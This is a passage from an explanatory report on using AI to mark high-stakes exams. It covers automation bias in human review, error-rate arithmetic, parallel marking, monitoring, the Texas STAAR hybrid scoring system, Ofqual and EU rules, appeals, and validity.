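A bigger obstacle is that candidates write in ordinary language, so their proofs have to be translated before Lean can check them. A program that does this may fill a gap the candidate left, and Lean would then be checking a better argument than the one on the page. The translation may also fail because of the program rather than the proof, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation as brittle. A successful translation that stays close to the candidate's steps is therefore good evidence for giving credit, but a failed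 one is weak evidence for refusing it. The examiner would need something like rule P, with a person checking every refusal.

Better theorem-proving software doesn't remove this problem. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best public model for writing formal proofs solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems they evaluated. Formal provers have improved greatly since then, but proving a theorem shows only that the theorem is true, which the examiner already knew.

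Lean doesn't award partial credit. An author can replace a missing step with a placeholder and have Lean check the rest, which shows exactly where the gap is. But Lean treats the gap the same way whether it is a routine calculation worth one point or the central idea of the problem. Graders still need a marking scheme and a judgment about where the argument was heading to decide how many points the finished part deserves.

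A valid proof can also be badly explained. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but it can't check whether another student could understand why. Mahinpei and colleagues' course had a separate rubric for writing quality, on which the two groups of teaching assistants agreed 95% of the time.

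## Human review, monitoring and the rules for high-stakes use

Most of the calculations so far assume that a teaching assistant who receives a doubtful mark will correct any error in it. But an assistant who sees the software's mark first may leave it unchanged even when it is wrong.

### Teachers checking a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave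 their own mark. The table shows how far those marks were from the fair one, on average.

| Suggested mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points too high | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggested mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap, based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and estimates the effect at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the suggested mark was too high, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought it came from an AI.

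The errors that remained under both labels were larger than the effect of the label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the mark, their own marks were 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was too low and 1.9 points if it was too high, so roughly half to two-thirds of the original 3-point error remained. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, probably explains part of this, but the experiment can't show how much because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers may also have wanted to give credit for effort, or to be stricter than a simple count.

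Goulas and colleagues link much of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. That explanation is weak, because teachers rated the marker's competence only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less competent than a colleague. The effect was clearest among humanities teachers and was small and uncertain among teachers of mathematics, science or computing, although the differences between groups are also uncertain. The study was a short survey about an imaginary student, and a teaching assistant who has to defend a mark may take more care.

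By contrast, radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gave AI predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. An examiner therefore has to measure, rather than predict, whether reviewers will trust the software too much or too little.

The Greek result is a particular concern for rule P, under which a person checks every refusal of credit. On a right-or-wrong item, a refusal is the only mark that can be too harsh, and the teachers deferred to the AI when its marks were harsh. If assistants let many wrong refusals stand, the rule protects candidates less than it appears to.

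### What an imperfect reviewer does to the error rate

Suppose a reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong marks and spoils a share w of the right ones. If a share q of the marks was wrong before the review, the share that is wrong afterwards is

q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × w

The table applies this to the invented sample of 1,000 marks used earlier for the error–coverage curve. It assumes that the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong marks and wrongly changes 2% of right ones, and these rates are also invented.

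| Group of 200 marks | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Most certain | 1 | 4.4 |
| Second | 3 | 5.1 |
| Third | 8 | 7.0 |
| Fourth | 28 | 14.6 |
| Least certain | 60 | 26.8 |

If the examiner refers only the last group, a perfect reviewer would leave 40 errors in the whole sample, while this reviewer leaves about 67. In the first two groups, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. With these rates, review reduces errors only where more than 3.2% of marks are wrong.

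An imperfect reviewer also changes the cost rule. With c as the cost of a review and L as the cost of an undetected error, a review is now worth doing only when

q > (c / L + w) / (d + w)

If preventing one error is worth 20 reviews, as before, the limit rises from 5% to 0.07 / 0.62, or about 11%. An examiner who sets the acceptance threshold as if reviewers were perfect will order many reviews that aren't worth doing.

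A reviewer who marks without seeing the software's mark might do better. If such a reviewer gets 5% of the 200 referred marks wrong, 10 errors remain among them instead of 27, and the total falls to 50.

### Parallel marking

*Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of school and vocational qualifications in England, compares several ways of combining software with human markers. If people review every automated mark, the software saves no effort, and reviewers may be swayed by the mark they see or accept it uncritically. Williamson also notes that people may be worse at checking a task than at doing it, especially when most of the work is right and they can skip the thinking that the task requires. Some legal researchers argue that if a person approves a decision without examining it, the software has in effect made it.

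In parallel marking, a person and the software mark the same response separately, so the software's mark doesn't anchor the person's. A second person reviews the response if the two marks differ. Suppose the software is wrong on 10% of responses to a right-or-wrong item, the first person is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14% of responses. If the second person decides those cases with a 5% error rate, 0.7% of all responses end up with a wrong mark. On another 0.5%, the software and the first person are both wrong, so they agree and nobody notices the error. The final error rate is 1.2%, compared with 5% for one human marker.

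If the software and the first person tend to miss the same errors, the improvement is smaller. If both were wrong on 3% of responses, the final error rate would be about 3.5%. Parallel marking also takes more human work than having one person mark everything, so it suits an exam board that wants to improve its marking more than one that wants to cut costs.

An examiner can get some of the benefit for less by hiding the automated mark from whoever reviews a referred response. The reviewer should also see the original page, in case the transcript is wrong. The reviewer can still infer from the referral that the automated mark was uncertain, but the examiner can make this harder to infer by mixing some accepted responses in with the referred ones.

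Williamson raises another problem, which hiding the mark doesn't solve. If software marks some responses and people mark others, candidates may in practice face slightly different criteria. If assistants are more generous than the software, a candidate whose handwriting triggers many referrals gains an advantage. The examiner can measure the difference by having assistants also mark a random sample of accepted work.

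### Monitoring after launch

That random sample is also the main way to check a system in use. The earlier upper bound of about 1%, from an audit that found no errors in 300 accepted marks, assumes that the auditors would have noticed every error. If they see the automated marks and catch only 60% of the wrong ones, the bound rises to 1.7%, so the audit should be blind too.

As a second check, the examiner can mix seeded responses, whose marks experts have already agreed on, into the ordinary flow of work. When the software marks the same seeds every day, a change in its marks suggests that the software itself has changed. If 2% of marks normally change from run to run, an examiner with 200 seeds should expect about four changes, and fifteen would almost never happen by chance.

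The examiner can also use seeds to test the reviewers. The examiner attaches wrong marks to some seeds and right marks to others, much as Goulas and colleagues did, and counts how many marks the reviewers change. If they correct 30 out of 50 wrong marks, d is about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.74. The examiner must remove the seeds before calculating scores.

The software should stay fixed while an exam is being marked. Williamson cites a warning that companies may change their models without notice, which is a reason to use a dated version or a model that the exam board runs itself. Settings matter as much as versions. In research that Williamson describes, lowering the temperature setting, which should make a model's output less random, made some models' marks more variable.

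Any change to the system or the candidates calls for a fresh calibration on human-marked responses:

| What changes | Why the old calibration may fail |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The same confidence may go with a different error rate, and a shift in severity moves the pass mark. |
| Prompt | New wording can change both the marks and the stated confidence. |
| Rubric | Earlier reference marks may follow criteria that no longer apply. |
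| Candidates | A new group may use different methods or notation, or deserve credit more or less often. |

For an exam board, the last two rows may apply every year. Williamson points out that boards in England write new papers for each exam session and almost never try out the questions beforehand. Some of the researchers Williamson cites recommend checking the software on every new exam, but admit that the extra human marking takes away much of the saving.

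Seeds won't reveal a change in the candidates, because the seeds stay the same. Students who learn that software marks their exam may start writing for it. Williamson describes tests in which essay markers built on BERT, the 2018 language model, gave undeservedly high scores to shuffled words and to nonsense in complex language. Random audits of current work can catch such changes if the examiner repeats them throughout the marking period.

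The examiner should also decide in advance how to respond to a bad audit result. Williamson asks whether one inappropriate mark means people must re-mark every response or only the affected ones. If the cause is a misread rubric item, re-marking that item for everyone may be enough. If nobody can find the cause, the examiner cannot reliably tell which other responses it affected.

### Hybrid scoring in Texas

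The Texas state tests, known as STAAR, combine software with human scorers on a large scale. An automated engine scores the short answers and essays first, and at least 25% of them then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. The San Antonio Report noted that this arrangement doesn't cover tests taken in Spanish. To build the engine, the agency collected 3,000 responses that humans had scored in two rounds, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported.

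A response goes to a person for one of three reasons. The engine may have low confidence in its score, meaning low confidence that a human would give the same score, according to an agency statement quoted by the Hays Free Press. The engine may also attach a "condition code" because the response is unusual. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from the regional education service centre ESC Region 13, lists the conditions, including blank or very short responses, mostly duplicated text, another language, text copied largely from the question's source material, and ideas that the engine doesn't recognize. The remaining responses in the 25% go to a person for quality control.

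The 25% includes responses with low confidence or a condition code, so it doesn't show how closely people check the engine's ordinary work. If those responses made up 15% of the total, for example, 10% would be left for quality control.

The Texas Education Agency uses human scores to monitor the engine, and it describes daily monitoring of both human and automated results for the December 2023 essays. In its study of the spring 2024 tests, the agency reports that every question met the performance criteria on a random sample of responses. This is better evidence of how the engine usually performs than the results for low-confidence responses. Human scorers nearly always agreed with the condition code for unfamiliar vocabulary. Two other codes performed adequately, and the agency planned to refine them.

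The dispute in Texas has been about staffing, cost, disclosure and teaching as well as accuracy. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune. The Dallas Express put the cost of human scoring at an estimated $15–20 million a year. It also reported that Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, had written to the education commissioner about the change, and that an agency spokesperson said a committee had known of the plans since August 2022. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, warned that the engine could repeat biases in its training data and push teachers toward formulaic writing. The union also criticized the agency for not yet releasing a promised technical report.

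Essay scores had also changed. The engine was one possible cause, but slides from the Texas Education Agency point to an earlier redesign of the test, which had changed both the essays and their rubrics. Comparing average scores from before and after both changes can't separate the effects of the redesign and the engine. Having people re-score a random sample of the same essays, without seeing the engine's scores, can show how the engine affected the results.

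### The rules in December 2026

Texas's system would probably not be allowed for school qualifications in England. Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work broke its rules, and added this to its published policy the following April (Ofqual, 2024). This is partly because the rules call for human judgment. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking". It is also a precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair.

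Ofqual revised the policy on July 16, 2026, to explain how it would support innovation and keep its rules proportionate, but the ban still stands. Ofqual said its "regulatory approach remains the same" in an announcement reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children.

Williamson interprets the ban as applying to AI used as the "sole or primary marker". On that reading, a filter that accepts 80% of automated marks without review would break the rules however low its error rate was. Ofqual allows the use of software to check human marking and encourages research on it. The 2024 policy distinguishes AI from computer-based marking in which human experts set out exactly which answers earn credit. Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees, so none of this applies to exams like those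 at ETH.

Another Ofqual rule, which is harder to test, requires an exam board to take account of all the evidence in a candidate's response that its rules allow. Williamson notes that with an opaque model, the board can show that it supplied the whole response, but not that the model used all of it. For example, the score might depend only on the first half of the response.

The European Union regulates such systems instead of banning them. Its AI Act classes software that evaluates learning outcomes, at any level of education, as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their systems, keep logs, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Those people need to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act mentions by name. Software that only checks a teacher's finished marks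 for inconsistencies may fall outside the high-risk class.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, including education, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

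### Appeals

Universities in England and Wales can usually reject a complaint that only disputes a mark. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints there, cannot consider matters of academic judgment. It defines these as matters on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), an article on a higher education news site, argues that automated marking could weaken universities' protection from such complaints. A student may be able to challenge whether an expert ever formed an opinion on the work, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact.

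In a case that Wonkhe describes, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI-detection tool. Wonkhe argues that if software had officially produced the first mark, the marker's account would have to cover what the human contributed, though this is a prediction and not a ruling.

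An examiner who wants to be able to answer an appeal should therefore keep a record for each mark:

- the page image and any transcript
- the model version, prompt and rubric
- the automated mark and its confidence
- the acceptance threshold and whether the mark went to a person
- who reviewed it, whether they saw the automated mark first, and what they changed

The record should also include the model's written justification, but this is weak evidence of why a candidate lost a point. Williamson cites research showing that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its mark.

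The person who decides an appeal should mark the work again without seeing the first mark. Otherwise, as in the Greek experiment, the reviewer starts from a harsh AI mark and may leave too much of it in place. Texas charges a fee for a rescore but waives it if the score changes, the Hays Free Press reported. A fee may deter requests, and few candidates will appeal against a mark that is too generous, so the share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the marker's error rate.

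### Agreement and validity

The case for automated marking starts with the weaknesses of human marking. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that exam boards already use double marking, moderation and statistical checks because markers get tired, drift and disagree. The association, which represents the industry, describes a project in which software matched moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses and sent less certain cases to people. Software can also mark faster and more cheaply, and Williamson accepts that it might release results sooner and remove some of the random error in human marking.

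Those benefits depend on the whole process, though. Software that marks cheaply may need expensive validation, and quick marking saves little time if every response still needs a careful human reading. Agreement of 91% also does not show whether the other 9% were harmless differences of one point or wrong decisions near a pass mark.

Agreement with human markers also doesn't show what the software is measuring. Suppose half the candidates in a physics exam write a correct derivation. Four-fifths of these also get the right final result, and nobody else does. Software that ignores the derivation and gives the derivation point to everyone with the right result would agree with human markers on 90% of responses, with a kappa of 0.8. But it would deny the point to one in five of the candidates who earned it, and students who learned how it worked could get the point without writing a derivation.

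Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a test's scores. Williamson sets out four claims an exam board might make for automated marks: that they predict human marks, complement them, replicate the way people mark, or improve on human marking. On its own, agreement with human marks supports only the claim of prediction. The physics marker predicts human marks well but doesn't assess the skill the derivation was supposed to test.

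An examiner could reveal this marker's faults by editing responses. The mark should fall when a sign error is added to a correct derivation without changing the final result, but not when the derivation is rewritten in different notation. The examiner can also compare the marks with other measures of the same skill, check that different groups of candidates get fair results, and watch for changes in how students prepare.

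Some consequences appear only after years of use. Many examiners in England are teachers, who bring what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that this expertise could decline if software replaced these examiners. Software trained on old marks could also keep a subject's standards fixed while the subject changes. In an article for Tes, an education magazine, Ofqual argues that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work, and that better accuracy alone wouldn't meet this expectation.

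Critics of the demand for transparency call it a double standard, because human markers can't fully explain their decisions either. Williamson reports the reply that institutions are designed to correct for the limits of individuals. Examiners train together, work to a common standard, and have colleagues who check their marks. This reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to exempt software from scrutiny, but it also supports building similar checks around the software, such as blind audits, seeded responses and appeals.

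Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that each exam needs its own evidence. Many of the marking studies behind this conclusion used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ETH exam suggest that those studies understate what newer models can do. Each exam still needs separate evidence, because a model that marks thermodynamics well may misjudge essays or proofs. Collecting that evidence is easiest to justify for a test that many similar candidates take in the same form every year, such as an English language test, and hardest for a one-off paper with a few hundred candidates.
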